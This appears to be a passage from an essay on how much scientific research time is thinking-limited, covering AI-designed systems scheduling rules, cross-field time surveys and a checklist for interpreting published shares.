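Computer systems research is close to mathematics because researchers can test a new scheduling rule by running it in a simulator. Cheng and colleagues used AI to write and test such rules. In most of their case studies, the AI's designs matched or beat the best existing human designs within a few hours, for a few dollars to tens of dollars. In one, the new algorithm for spreading work across chips ran five times faster than the best-known baseline.

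The AI took over only two stages, which the students had estimated took 41.6% of their time. Even if those stages took no time, the formula limits the speedup of the whole project to about 1.7 times. Cheng and colleagues say that their approach makes choosing a problem, building the evaluation framework and writing the paper neither easier nor harder. All of these stages involve a lot of thinking, so the 1.7 figure limits the speedup from automating two stages, not the speedup from faster thinking.

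The results also depend on the simulator. Cheng and colleagues note that it is hard to build one for complex systems that is accurate and takes little compute. If a simulator leaves out something important, a search can quickly find a rule that works only in simulation. Fields such as materials science have the same problem, since a simulation of a new alloy is only as reliable as the measurements used to validate it.

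### Do fields differ more than methods?

Published figures vary widely, and differences between fields seem like the natural explanation. One can test this by holding the field fixed and varying the method, then doing the reverse.

Estimates vary widely within a single field. They range from 5% to 73% for biomedicine and from 11% to over 60% for the share of software developers' time spent coding. The chemists' table gives figures from 6% to 56%.

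The best comparison between fields using nearly the same method comes from the surveys by Hebenstreit and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, which both asked researchers to divide their time among stages. Carrying out experiments took 27.5% of the time in biomedicine, and evaluation took 20.1% in computer systems. The gap is only about 7 points, even though biomedical researchers wait for cells and systems researchers wait mostly for software. This may be because quick tests lead systems researchers to run more of them. The comparison is weak because one group was eight senior scientists and the other was 31 students, and both stages mix thinking with waiting.

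*New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023) compares how professors in different fields divide their working hours, but like the Norwegian survey, it treats research as a single category. *The Dissemination and Use of Recorded Scientific Information* describes two field studies, one of chemists and one of physicists, covering about 2,200 people. Both studies focused on communication, so their categories would probably cause the same problems as the 1957 categories.

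Differences between people can also hide differences between fields. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, the share of time that professors spent on research had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of professors spent less than 19% or more than 59% of their time on research. Comparing a dozen people from each of two fields could easily produce a gap that came from who happened to answer.

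The published figures therefore don't support the claim that estimates differ more between fields than between methods. The claim could still be true of thinking-limited shares themselves. With 2 days of thinking per round, the waits in the cycle-time table gave shares from 2% to over 99%, a wider spread than any choice of method produced. Wet-lab scientists were also much more likely than dry-lab scientists to lose work when laboratories closed in 2020. To settle the question, researchers would need to keep the same kind of log for projects in several fields with different waits, and sort the entries by the same rule.

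### Checklist for reading a published share

1. Find the denominator, which may be working hours, calendar time or a number of tasks.
2. List the activities that the source counts as thinking, then add them up again without the largest one you would dispute.
3. Check whether thinking is the part that speeds up or the part that stays slow.
4. Note where the clock starts and stops, especially whether it includes grant applications and peer review.
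5. Find out whether the figure comes from a log, from memory, from an imagined case or from an assumption, and how many people supplied it.
6. If the share comes from a change in speed, don't use it to forecast a much larger change.
7. Check whether it describes a task, a project or a field.
8. Look for the date and the tools in use.
9. Compare the share with the waits. Suppose someone says that 73% of a 12-month project was thinking-limited. That leaves about 99 days for everything else. If the project needed ten rounds of drug chemistry in a row, with a 13-day wait in each, the waits alone took 130 days, so the 73% must be measuring something else.
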